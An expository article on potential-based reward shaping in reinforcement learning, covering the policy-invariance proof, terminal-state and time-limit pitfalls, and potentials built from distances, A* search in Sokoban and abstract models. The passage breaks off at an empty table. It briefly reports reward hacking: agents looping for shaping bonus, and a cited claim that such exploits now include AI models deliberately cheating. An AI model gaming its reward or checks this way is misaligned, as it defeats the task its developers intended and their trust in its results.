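# Turning prior knowledge into potential functions for reinforcement learning: automated methods and their reliability

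## Rewards, values and the ways of giving an agent prior knowledge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and in many tasks it is zero almost all the time. For example, a robot may get a reward only when it has put a part in its slot, and a game-playing program only when the game is over. Learning is slow when rewards are this rare. Developers usually know something about the task beforehand, and one way to give the agent that knowledge is a potential function, written Φ, which assigns each state of the task a number for how promising it is. The agent then receives extra reward for moving to more promising states. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that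 extra reward built from a potential function in a particular way leaves the best behaviour for the task unchanged. Researchers have since devised many methods that build the function automatically from maps, plans, recorded demonstrations or the output of language models.

What the proof protects is easiest to see on a small example, which also serves to introduce the vocabulary.

### A corridor with one reward

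In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of 31 cells, numbered 0 to 30. The state is the cell it occupies, and in each state it can move left or right by one cell (in cell 0, moving left leaves it where it is). It receives a reward of 1 for entering cell 30 and 0 for every other move. This is the task reward, the original reward that defines the task before anyone adds to it. The developer chose it to express an intended behaviour, here "get to the far end quickly", and it may express that behaviour well or badly.

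Cell 30 is a terminal state, so an episode (one run from the start) ends when the agent reaches it. Developers often also set a time limit, say 100 steps, which ends the episode while the agent is still in the corridor with reward ahead of it. The proof about potential functions treats these two kinds of ending differently.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. This sum usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return of an episode is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. If γ is 0.95, an agent that walks straight down the corridor and receives its reward of 1 on the thirtieth step has a return of 0.95²⁹, or about 0.23. Taking one step back and one forward again along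 the way would lower the return to about 0.20, whereas without discounting both routes would have a return of 1.

The value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a given policy. Under the best policy, cell 29 has value 1, cell 28 has 0.95, and so on down to 0.23 in cell 0. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. An agent that had the correct Q-values for the best policy would need no further planning, since it could take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

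Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, estimates these numbers from experience. Grześ (2010), in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, gives its update rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward received, s′ the next state and α a learning rate. The bracket compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Suppose all Q-values start at zero and α is 0.5. The first time the agent steps from cell 29 into the goal, Q(29, right) rises to 0.5, because the reward is 1 and nothing follows a terminal state. The next time it steps from 28 to 29, Q(28, right) rises to 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.24. Knowledge of the goal spreads backwards through the corridor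 in this way, one cell at a time.

### How long the first reward takes

None of this begins until the agent has reached the goal once. Before then, all its Q-values are zero, so it has no reason to prefer either action, and if it breaks ties at random, it walks at random. A random walk from cell 0 to cell 30 takes 930 steps on average, while the direct route takes 30. If episodes are cut off at 100 steps, the agent reaches the goal in about one episode in 225, so it takes more than 22,000 steps on average to receive its first reward. If the corridor is ten cells longer, the agent reaches the goal in only about one episode in 11,400.

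In a corridor, a wrong step also takes only one step to undo. If each wrong step returned the agent to cell 0, the agent would have to step right thirty times in a row, which a random walk does about once in a billion attempts.

The agent learns little even from its first success. If it then walked straight to the goal every time, it would still need thirty successful episodes before the estimate for cell 0 rose above zero. Refinements of the algorithm shorten this second phase. Eligibility traces, for example, pass each update back to recently visited states as well as to the last one, but they do not help in the first phase, when there is no reward to pass back. Several generations of algorithms later, Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

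### Ways of supplying what the developer knows

Anyone who looks at the corridor knows that the agent should go right. A developer can add that knowledge at several points in the learning process, and these options differ in what they require of the developer and in how they fail.

The most direct way to give an agent prior knowledge is to set its initial Q-values. The developer must supply a value for every state-action pair, or a formula that computes one. Grześ distinguishes two uninformed ways of setting them. An optimistic start gives every action the highest possible value. Each action then loses value when the agent tries it, so the agent moves on to untried ones. A pessimistic start gives all actions the same low value, so the agent concentrates on actions that have led to reward so far. Informed values do better than either. With the correct values, the corridor agent walks straight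 to the goal in its first episode.

Experience eventually overwrites wrong initial values, but this can take a while. Suppose the table is right except that it gives pushing left against the wall in cell 0 a value of 1. Each push lowers that estimate by 2.5 per cent, so the agent has to push 59 times before moving right has the higher value. Setting a value too low is worse, because an agent that mostly takes the action with the highest value will try an undervalued one only by chance, and so will seldom collect the evidence needed to correct its estimate. Large tasks need a neural network instead of a table, and Grześ notes that it is far from obvious how to make a network start with chosen values, or how to keep them from changing rapidly once training begins.

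Demonstrations require less analysis but more labour, because someone has to perform the task while a system records the states and actions. Schaal, in *Learning From Demonstration*, observes that people rarely learn a task from scratch, and investigates using demonstrations to prime the Q-function, the value function or the policy. In the corridor, one recording of a walk to the goal would replace those first 22,000 steps. A bad demonstration does less harm if the agent goes on learning from reward, because it can then improve on what it was shown. An agent that only copies will repeat the teacher's detours and have no guidance in states the teacher never visited.

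Rules about actions are easy to write. "Never go left" brings the corridor agent to the goal in 30 steps with no learning. But a strict rule excludes some policies, and if the best policy is one of them (say the route to the goal includes one bend to the left), the agent cannot find it however much experience it gets. A softer rule only makes some actions more likely than others. An agent that goes right with probability three quarters reaches the goal within 100 steps in more than 98 per cent of episodes. If bad advice makes it go right with probability one quarter instead, its chance falls below one in a trillion, compared with one in 225 for an agent with no advice. The agent could in principle still discover that the advice was bad, but only by reaching the goal, which in practice it would never do.

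A developer who knows roughly how the task works can instead write a simplified model of which actions lead where, and let a planning algorithm compute values or a route from it. As with initial values, overly pessimistic mistakes in a model are harder to correct than overly optimistic ones. If the model omits a real wall, the agent walks up to it, finds it and can correct the model, but if the model includes a wall that does not exist, the planner finds no route through it and the agent may never go to check. One family of algorithms treats every unknown action as the best possible one and, with high probability, acts near-optimally on all but a limited number of steps. Grześ uses the asymmetry to build partial knowledge about the effects of actions into the initial models of such algorithms, and proves that the guarantee still holds with fewer states left to explore.

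The remaining channel is the shaping reward, an extra reward added to the task reward during training. Bahrpeyma separates it from methods that replace the task reward altogether and from guidance that works alongside the reward. The developer has to decide which moves deserve a bonus and how large it should be. For the corridor, that might be a small bonus for each step to the right, so that the agent learns something from its first move. Shaping reward requires no access to the inside of the learner, so it works as well with a neural network as with a table. Grześ adds that it stays consistent throughout training, while initial values drift away. However, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner whose Q-values start from a potential function makes the same updates as one that receives shaping reward derived from that function.

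This equivalence does not hold for extra reward in general. A bad initial value is a wrong estimate of future reward, which experience can correct, but a badly chosen bonus becomes part of what the agent maximises, so further training makes the agent better at collecting it.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The standard example comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998). In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning that uses eligibility traces. An untrained agent was very unlikely to stay upright and reach a distant goal by chance, so they rewarded it for driving towards the goal. In the first experiments, they did not penalize it for driving away.

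The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm remark that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). On a circle of radius 30 metres, with the goal far away, each lap takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres back. The agent was rewarded for moving closer but not penalised for moving away.

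Klassen reduces the case to a row of states in which every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, without discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1, so a trip forward and back earns 1 and returns the agent to where it started. The agent can therefore always earn more by making another round trip before finishing than by finishing now.

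Discounting limits the damage without removing it, as the corridor shows. If the agent receives a bonus b for each step right and nothing for steps left, then stepping from cell 29 into the goal earns 1 + b and ends the episode. Stepping back to 28 and forward again forever earns γb / (1 − γ²), which is about 9.74b for γ = 0.95. The loop earns more once b exceeds roughly 0.114. A bonus of 0.10 is harmless here, but with a bonus of 0.12 the best policy is to go to cell 29 and then step back and forth without ever entering the goal. With γ = 0.99 the threshold drops to about 0.02. The threshold is easy to calculate for the corridor, but in a task worth automating it depends on values that nobody knows before the agent has learned them.

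DeepMind (2020) describes another case like the bicycle. An agent in a boat-racing game earned shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and its best policy became going round in circles instead of finishing the race. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, places the boat at the start of a series of exploits that now includes deliberate cheating by AI models.

Randløv and Alstrøm described their mistake as not punishing driving away, which suggests a fix. If a step in the wrong direction in Klassen's example carries an extra penalty of 3, a step forward and back brings a total penalty of 2, the same as the task itself gives for two steps, so the agent no longer gains from the loop. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this sort to shaping rewards that do not derive from a potential function. Removing the gain from one loop by hand is simple,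 but it is harder to establish whether extra reward can guide an agent through any task, including loops and detours its developer has not thought of, without changing the task.

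## The potential-based form and the conditions of its guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell showed that extra reward can do this if it has a particular form. For every move from a state s to a next state s′, the agent receives the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward. Their theorem is that a policy is optimal with this shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it. This property is policy invariance, and shaping of this form is potential-based shaping. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back, so a bicycle riding in circles would lose on one half of each lap what it had gained on the other.

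### The proof

Take any path of n steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, with task rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. Without shaping, its return is U = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ. With shaping, it is

U′ = U + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁). The second, multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), and the two cancel. Every state between the first and the last appears twice in this way, once with a plus and once with a minus, and with the same power of γ. This cancelling is known as telescoping, and it leaves only the two ends of the path:

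U′ = U + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) still depends on where the agent ends up. If the path goes on for ever, the term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed bounds. If the path ends in a terminal state, the term is zero provided that Φ is zero there. In both cases

U′ = U − Φ(s₀).

This holds for every path, so it also holds for the average over all the paths that chance may produce. If the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows some policy, its expected return with shaping is its expected return without shaping, minus Φ(s). Choosing the best policy on both sides gives

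Q′∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q∗ is the Q-function of the best policy for the original task and Q′∗ its counterpart for the shaped one. The subtracted number depends on the state but not on the action. All actions in a state therefore lose the same amount, and the best one remains the best.

Klassen derives the same equation differently. He subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which defines Q∗(s, a) as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and obtains the Bellman equation of the shaped task. He also points out that the identity holds for every policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the optimum with shaping also does so without it, which is useful because learners rarely reach the exact optimum.

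### A good potential and a reversed one

In the corridor of 31 cells, with γ = 0.95, a natural potential is Φ = −d/30, where d is the number of cells left to the goal. It rises from −1 in cell 0 to 0 in the goal. The first step to the right earns 0.95 × (−29/30) + 1, or about 0.082, while pushing against the wall in cell 0 earns 0.05. From its first moves, the agent can distinguish the two actions without having reached the goal.

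If the developer gets the sign wrong and uses Φ = +d/30, the first step to the right gives a reward of −0.082 and pushing against the wall gives −0.05, so the agent's first experiences favour the wrong action. However, the ranking of whole episodes by return stays the same.

| Behaviour from cell 0 | Task reward only | With Φ = −d/30 | With Φ = +d/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.226 | 1.226 | −0.774 |
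| One step back and one forward on the way | 0.204 | 1.204 | −0.796 |
| Never reaching the goal | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Each column differs from the first by a constant, −Φ(cell 0). The detour lowers the return by 0.022 in all three, and going straight is always best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the guarantee does not depend on whether the potential is correct. A bad potential can still slow learning and waste exploration.

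The good potential can also give positive shaping reward for a loop, as in the bicycle example, but the loop does not raise the agent's total. Stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 and back gives a discounted shaping reward of 0.0975. The agent is then back in cell 0, where the rest of its shaping reward is worth 1, but the two-step delay reduces that to 0.9025. The sum is 0.0975 + 0.9025 = 1, exactly what the agent would have collected without the loop. Bahrpeyma also says that a cycle may give positive shaping reward, but that no policy can raise its total by going round it.

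### Other forms of extra reward

The second half of the theorem covers shaping rewards that depend on the transition but do not derive from any potential. Each such reward makes a wrong policy optimal in at least one environment, though not necessarily in all, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) also explain. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only form certain to be safe when a developer knows nothing about where actions lead or how the task rewards them.

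A bonus that is not derived from a potential function can still be harmless in some environments. For example, the bonus of 0.10 for each step to the right did no harm in the corridor with γ = 0.95.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the potential-based form differs from others. Grześ writes the search for the best policy as a linear programme whose variables count how often the agent takes each action in each state. A potential-based shaping reward adds only a constant to the objective, whatever the transition probabilities are. With another form, such as Φ(s′) − Φ(s) without the discount factor, the amount added still depends on the variables. To keep the best policy unchanged, the developer would then have to fit the shaping reward to the particular transition probabilities, for example by making its expected value the same for every action in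 every state.

Someone who knows the environment has a wider choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Bahrpeyma reviews several constructions that rely on extra structure instead. One of them, generalized reward matching, gives the agent a bonus for exploring and subtracts all of it, adjusted for discounting, by the end of the episode.

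Most handmade bonuses have no such correction. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, analyse a common bonus that rewards steps towards the goal and ignores steps away from it. In their grid world, an agent that moves back and forth forever between two neighbouring cells collects a discounted bonus of about 2.0, which is more than the task reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal.

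### The ideal potential

All potentials preserve the optimal policy, but some are more useful than others. If Φ is V∗, the value function of the optimal policy, then by the equation above, the optimal value function of the shaped task is V∗ − V∗, which is zero in every state.

In the corridor, every step to the right then earns exactly 0, including the last one, where subtracting Φ(cell 29) = 1 cancels the task reward of 1. A step to the left from cell 29 earns 0.95 × 0.95 − 1 = −0.0975. Any step that is not part of the best policy earns an immediate negative reward equal to the full loss that the mistake will cause later. The agent could therefore act optimally by considering only the next reward, without waiting for information about the goal to propagate back through its estimates.

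Klassen concludes that one way to define a good potential is to approximate V∗. A developer who already had V∗ would not need to train an agent, so building a potential means estimating the value function before training, from whatever knowledge is easier to get than experience. The estimate can be crude, since Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that Ng and colleagues also found shaping can help when Φ is far from V∗.

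### The equivalence with initial values

If a potential is an estimate of value, the developer could also write it straight into the agent's table of Q-values. Wiewiora's proof that this comes to the same thing for Q-learning compares two learners that go through the same experiences with the same learning rate. The first starts with Q-values of zero and receives shaping reward. The second starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. The claim is that the second table always equals the first plus Φ(s). This is true at the start. Suppose it is true up to some moment, and both learners now process a move from s to s′ with task reward r. The first learner's error, the amount by which its estimate was off, is

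r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The second learner's error is

r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can be moved outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Both learners therefore make the same correction, and their tables still differ by Φ(s). In the corridor with Φ = −d/30, the first learner's initial step to the right produces an error of 0.082, which comes entirely from the shaping reward. The second learner gets no reward for that step, but its error is also 0.082, the discounted value of cell 1 (−0.918) minus the value of cell 0 (−1).

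Equal corrections lead to equal behaviour only if the agent's rule for choosing actions is unaffected by adding a constant to all the Q-values of a state. The usual rules meet this condition: greedy choice takes the action with the highest value, ε-greedy choice does the same except for an occasional random action, and softmax choice depends only on the differences between values. A rule that chose actions in proportion to their Q-values would not meet it, because it would take the better action two thirds of the time with values of 1 and 2, but only slightly more than half the time with 11 and 12.

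Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, related methods and their versions with eligibility traces, but the argument also requires a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network does not meet this condition, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Wiewiora still expected that shaping might keep an advantage in continuous state spaces, because any function of the state can serve as the potential, including one that the learner could not represent.

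Khabibullaev and Dandekar give a version for actor-critic algorithms, in which one network chooses actions and a second, the critic, estimates values. If the critic has learned V − Φ instead of V, its errors are the same as without shaping. However, their agent sees only a small window of the map, and Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map, so the critic's input does not fully determine the value it has to estimate.

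### Potentials over states and actions

Some knowledge is about actions, such as "brake in this state". A potential over states can express it only indirectly, by giving a higher number to the state that braking leads to. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora et al., 2003) extended the theory to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on both state and action. In its look-ahead advice method, the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action.

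The sum telescopes as before, but the term left over from the start of the path is now −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. The learned values become Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the action that the developer recommends has its value reduced the most. For example, let the potential in the corridor be 0.5 for moving right and 0 for moving left. In cell 29, the true values are 1 for right and 0.9025 for left, so the learned values are 0.5 and 0.9025. An agent that took the action with the highest learned value would go left, although the developer recommends right and right has the higher true value.

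The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. This restores the values of 1 and 0.9025 and lets the advice influence the first choice, when all learned values are still zero. However, the developer needs access to the part of the program that selects actions, whereas with a potential over states, access to the reward is enough.

A second method, look-back advice, avoids this. Its shaping reward is Φ(s, a) for the current state-action pair minus 1/γ times the potential of the previous pair. After the sum telescopes, the remaining term depends on the previous state and action, which the current choice cannot affect. However, the reward now depends on what the agent did one step earlier.

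### The conditions

The proof makes few demands on the potential, but a program that generates potentials automatically can violate each of them.

- Φ is bounded. Any potential over finitely many states is, so the condition matters for continuous or unlimited state spaces. In an endless corridor with Φ(cell k) = 1/γᵏ, an agent that walks right for ever has a leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) of exactly 1, however long it walks. An agent that stays near the start has a leftover of 0, so the two returns no longer shift by the same amount.
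- The γ in the shaping reward is the γ with which the agent discounts. Leaving it out gives Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals the correct shaping reward plus an extra payment of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step. If cells 28 and 29 both have potential 2 and the goal has 0, an agent without the discount factor gets nothing for moving between the two cells and 1 − 2 = −1 for entering the goal, so it is better off staying out. With the factor, moving between them for ever costs a total of 2, and entering the goal is best again.
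- Φ depends only on what the state contains. Suppose a doorway has potential 1 on the first visit and 0 afterwards, and the state does not record whether the agent has been there. The agent earns γ for arriving, and by the time it leaves, the potential has dropped to 0, so it never pays the bonus back. The remedy is to make the missing information part of the state. (Potentials that change during training can also be safe, but they need a form of their own.)
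- Φ is zero in every terminal state, but keeps its ordinary value where only a time limit has ended the episode.

Reward functions written by language models can easily violate the second and third conditions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports that its generated rewards leave out the discount correction and may contain penalties for stagnation, and it does not claim policy invariance for them. Even a milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once may change which path is best.

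The third condition depends on the state of the environment, not on the agent's view of it. The telescoping holds for every path, including those of an agent with a limited view, such as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's.

### Terminal states

In a room with two exits, exit A gives a reward of 1 and exit B gives 0, so the agent should take exit A. Suppose Φ(B) = 2, Φ is 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9. With shaping, leaving through A still gives 1, but leaving through B gives 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. The shaping reward changes the best policy even though it has exactly the form in the theorem.

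Grześ published a counterexample of this kind and traced it to the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ). When an episode ends in a terminal state, this term does not shrink to zero, and it varies between policies because the agent's actions determine which terminal state it reaches. Ng and colleagues left the shaping reward undefined for moves out of a goal state because the agent makes no such moves. According to Grześ, they did not consider the potential of the goal state itself, which is part of the shaping reward for moving into that state.

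In theory the discrepancy can disappear, because a terminal state is equivalent to a state that the agent never leaves. If the agent stayed in B and kept receiving shaping reward there, each further step would give it 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Discounted to the start, these rewards sum to −1.8, which cancels the gain. But training programs stop the episode at the exit, so the agent never receives these negative rewards. Setting Φ(B) to zero also removes the discrepancy, without requiring the episode to continue forever.

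Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move. This fails, as he later explained, because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. If the potential of 2 is placed on the doorway in front of exit B, the agent receives 1.8 for stepping into the doorway and keeps it when the final move carries no shaping reward, while the route through a similar doorway to exit A is worth only 0.9. With zero potential at the exit, the final move instead carries a shaping reward of −2, or −1.8 after discounting, and the route to B is worth 0 again.

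Terminal states can have any potential without discounting, as long as they all share it, but with discounting their potential must be zero, even if there is only one goal. For example, if the goal in the corridor had potential −2 and all other cells had potential 0, the shaped reward for entering it would be 1 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.9, and the best policy would be never to enter the goal.

The rule also matters when several agents learn together. Potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. But Grześ shows that in a two-agent game ending in a payoff of 10, 9 or −10, a large potential on the final state with −10 creates a new equilibrium in which both agents head for that state.

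Grześ finds a further consequence for algorithms that plan with a learned model and treat unexplored states as the best possible. A planned path ends when it reaches an unexplored state, so that state acts as a terminal state. If all unexplored states have zero potential, the shaping cancels out of every planned path and does not influence exploration. To guide exploration, the developer has to give promising unexplored states a higher potential. Grześ proves that the algorithm remains optimistic as long as none of these potentials is negative.

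### Time limits

An episode can also end because time has run out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning environments, calls this truncation and distinguishes it from termination. After termination nothing more can happen, so the value of what follows is zero. After truncation the agent could have gone on collecting reward, so the learner should bootstrap, which means using its estimate of the last state's value. According to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), treating time-outs as terminations is a common mistake.

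The potential has to follow the same distinction. Suppose the corridor agent, with Φ = −d/30, steps from cell 9 to cell 10 and the time limit then cuts the episode off. The correct shaping reward is 0.95 × (−20/30) + 21/30, or about 0.067. If the program sets the potential of cell 10 to zero because the episode is over, the reward becomes 0.70, about ten times what the same step earns in the middle of an episode.

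Grześ nevertheless requires zero potential wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This is right when the limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts exactly 100 moves. The best action may then depend on the remaining time, so the state has to include it. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that observes the remaining time learns to jump forward just before the end to gain distance. But most time limits serve only to restart a stuck agent, and for these the zero-potential requirement is wrong if the learner bootstraps.

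Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat their limit of 324 steps in this second way and calculate how much the cut-off can distort the returns of recorded episodes. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 0.04 times the largest absolute value of the potential. With a limit of 20 steps, it could reach 0.82 times that value, so short episodes depend much more on correct bootstrapping.

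## Potentials computed from distances, search and simplified models

In a task with a goal, a program can often estimate the ideal potential, the optimal value function, from the distance to the goal alone. When actions have predictable effects, the optimal value of a state d steps from the goal is −d if every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, or γᵈ⁻¹ if the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, as in the corridor.

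### Distance to the goal

Straight-line distance requires only the coordinates of the agent and the goal. It is proportional to the number of steps if the agent can move in any direction and there are no obstacles. Manhattan distance, the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, suits an agent that moves along a grid, but it also ignores walls. Ng and colleagues used it in their early experiments, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that those grids had no walls, so it equalled the length of the shortest path.

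Where there are walls, a program can compute shortest-path distances to the goal with a single breadth-first search. The search starts at the goal, labels the neighbouring cells 1, labels their unlabelled neighbours 2, and continues until every reachable cell has a number. This method requires a correct map and assumes that every move takes one step. If the agent needs a separate action to turn, for example, the number of cells understates the number of actions.

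Suppose the goal is two cells east of the agent, with a wall in between, and the only opening is five cells to the north. The shortest route takes 12 steps (five north, two east and five south), but the Manhattan distance is 2. With Φ = −d/10 and γ = 0.95, the first step north raises the Manhattan distance to 3 and gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × (−0.3) + 0.2 = −0.085, while bumping into the wall gives 0.01. With the shortest-path distance, the step north gives 0.155 and the bump 0.06. Both potentials preserve the optimal policy, but with the Manhattan potential the agent at first learns to stay at the wall.

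Khabibullaev and Dandekar review several studies in which rewarding closeness to the goal worked poorly. Trott and colleagues (2019) found that such rewards can trap agents in mazes. In drone flights at 9 metres per second, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a success rate of zero with straight-line distance and 43.75 per cent with shortest-path distance. Most of these studies did not use the exact potential-based formula, so they are only indirect evidence about potentials. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did use it in their own controlled comparison, and shortest-path distance also did better there, in a grid with lava.

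### Search in Sokoban

Breadth-first search from the goal works when each state is just a location on the map. It soon becomes impractical in the puzzle game Sokoban, where a worker pushes boxes onto marked targets, because the number of states grows rapidly with the number of boxes. On a board with 64 free cells, the worker and three boxes have about 2.5 million possible arrangements, and with ten boxes there are about 8 trillion. The worker cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there and one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

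Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, ran A* search from the positions the agent encountered instead. A* always extends the partial solution with the lowest total of moves so far plus estimated moves remaining. If it finds a solution of d(s) moves from position s, the potential is Φ(s) = −d(s).

The estimate of the remaining moves adds up the Manhattan distances from every misplaced box to every free target, which can be too high. For example, if two boxes are four cells apart and each is one push from its own target, the estimate is 1 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 12, but a well-placed worker needs only seven moves. A* guarantees a shortest solution only if the estimate never exceeds the true number of moves, so some of the distances in the potential may be too long.

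The agent was a neural network that received the screen image and learned by A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. The task reward was 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and −0.1 for each move. The agent learned to solve 100 one-box puzzles, which take 6.5 moves on average, within 60,000 steps even without shaping, and about four times faster with it. The gap was wider on 100 puzzles with two boxes and 60 with three, which take about 12 moves. With shaping, the agent solved them within 50,000 steps, but without it the agent solved only about a fifth.

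Yang and colleagues tested the agent on the puzzles it had trained on, so the results do not show that it could solve new ones. A* also had to be able to solve every puzzle beforehand. The gain from training was a single network that plays all of them without searching. For harder puzzles, as the paper acknowledges, A* finds no solution in reasonable time, so the method cannot provide a potential function.

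The method also departs from the theorem by leaving the discount factor out of the shaping formula, although the agent trained with γ = 0.99. This adds a penalty of 0.01 × d(s′) to every step. Twelve moves from the solution, the added penalty is 0.12, which is more than the game's own penalty for a move. It probably does little harm here because it favours short solutions.

The other departure concerns unsolvable positions, for which A* returns no distance. Yang and colleagues give the agent a shaping reward of −(d(s) + 1) for moving from a solvable position s to an unsolvable one, and no shaping reward after that. Suppose a puzzle with two boxes is 12 moves from its solution. If the agent immediately jams one box in a corner and then places the other, its total shaping reward is −13. If it places the other box first, which leaves six moves to go, and then jams the first, the total is 6 −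 7 = −1. Both paths end in the same position, so a true potential would have given them the same total, apart from discounting. The rule still favours solving the puzzle, which gives a total of 12, but the guarantee no longer applies. Yang and colleagues could have satisfied the theorem by giving all unsolvable positions the same potential, lower than that of any solvable position.

### Solving a simplified model

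When searching the full task takes too much computation, a program can solve a smaller, abstract model of it instead. Each state in the model stands for a group of states in the full task, such as all the positions in one room. The model specifies the possible transitions between groups, along with their probabilities and rewards. A developer can write these numbers down from a map, or a program can estimate them from sample runs.

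Value iteration then solves the model. It gives every group a value of zero and repeatedly replaces each value with the best available reward plus the discounted value of the group that follows, until the values stop changing. Each state in the full task takes its group's value as its potential:

Φ(s) = V̄(g(s)),

where g(s) is the group that contains s and V̄ is the optimal value function of the model.

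*Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions* (Marthi, 2007) presents a method for learning a shaped reward from groups of states and multi-step behaviours that the developer supplies. Bahrpeyma credits it with showing that a program can compute a potential that developers had specified by hand, and contrasts it with later methods that learn the group values while the agent trains.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) uses a series of models of the same task, each coarser than the last. For a robot, the full task may use its exact position and speed, the next model only its grid cell, and the coarsest only its room. The program solves the coarsest model first and uses its values as potentials for learning in the next finer one. The developer has to specify which cell each position belongs to and which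 room each cell belongs to, but not which of the robot's movements correspond to "go to the next room".

On a map with four rooms, ordinary Q-learning did almost as well as the agent with room potentials. On a map with eight rooms, ordinary Q-learning did not converge in reasonable time, while the agent with room potentials reached the optimum steadily. That agent was also faster than Delayed Q-learning, a variant with a proven limit on learning time, even when Cipollone and colleagues counted the steps spent solving the room model.

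Cipollone and colleagues deliberately do not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. If they did, all episodes that miss the goal would have the same return, and the agent could not tell from the return how close it came. To recover the optimal policy for the original task, they train two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other receives only the task reward and produces the final policy. This requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about the best policy while a different policy chooses the actions.

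The departure from the theorem is smaller than it appears. In the tasks analysed, the goal's value is already zero, so the remaining potentials belong to states where a time limit stopped the episode. A learner that bootstraps at time limits should keep those potentials.

### Matching the time scales

An abstract model has its own discount factor, which applies to each move between groups rather than to each single step. For example, suppose three rooms, A, B and C, lie in a row, with the goal behind C. The model has one action, which takes the agent to the next room, and a reward of 1 for entering the goal. With an abstract discount factor of 0.9, the first sweep of value iteration gives C a value of 1, the second gives B 0.9 and the third gives A 0.81. The goal is a terminal state, so its value stays 0.

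If the agent also discounts by 0.9 per step, stepping from A into B earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and waiting in A earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081. These rewards would be ideal if each room took one step to cross. If crossing a room takes about five steps, however, the agent receives −0.081 for each of the first four and 0 for the fifth, so it is penalized even when it takes the best path through A.

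The goal is three steps away in the model but fifteen for the agent. At the entrance of A, the potential is 0.81, but the true value is 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. To correct this, each room in the model should be discounted as heavily as five of the agent's steps, which gives an abstract discount factor of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

| | Abstract discount 0.9 | Abstract discount 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
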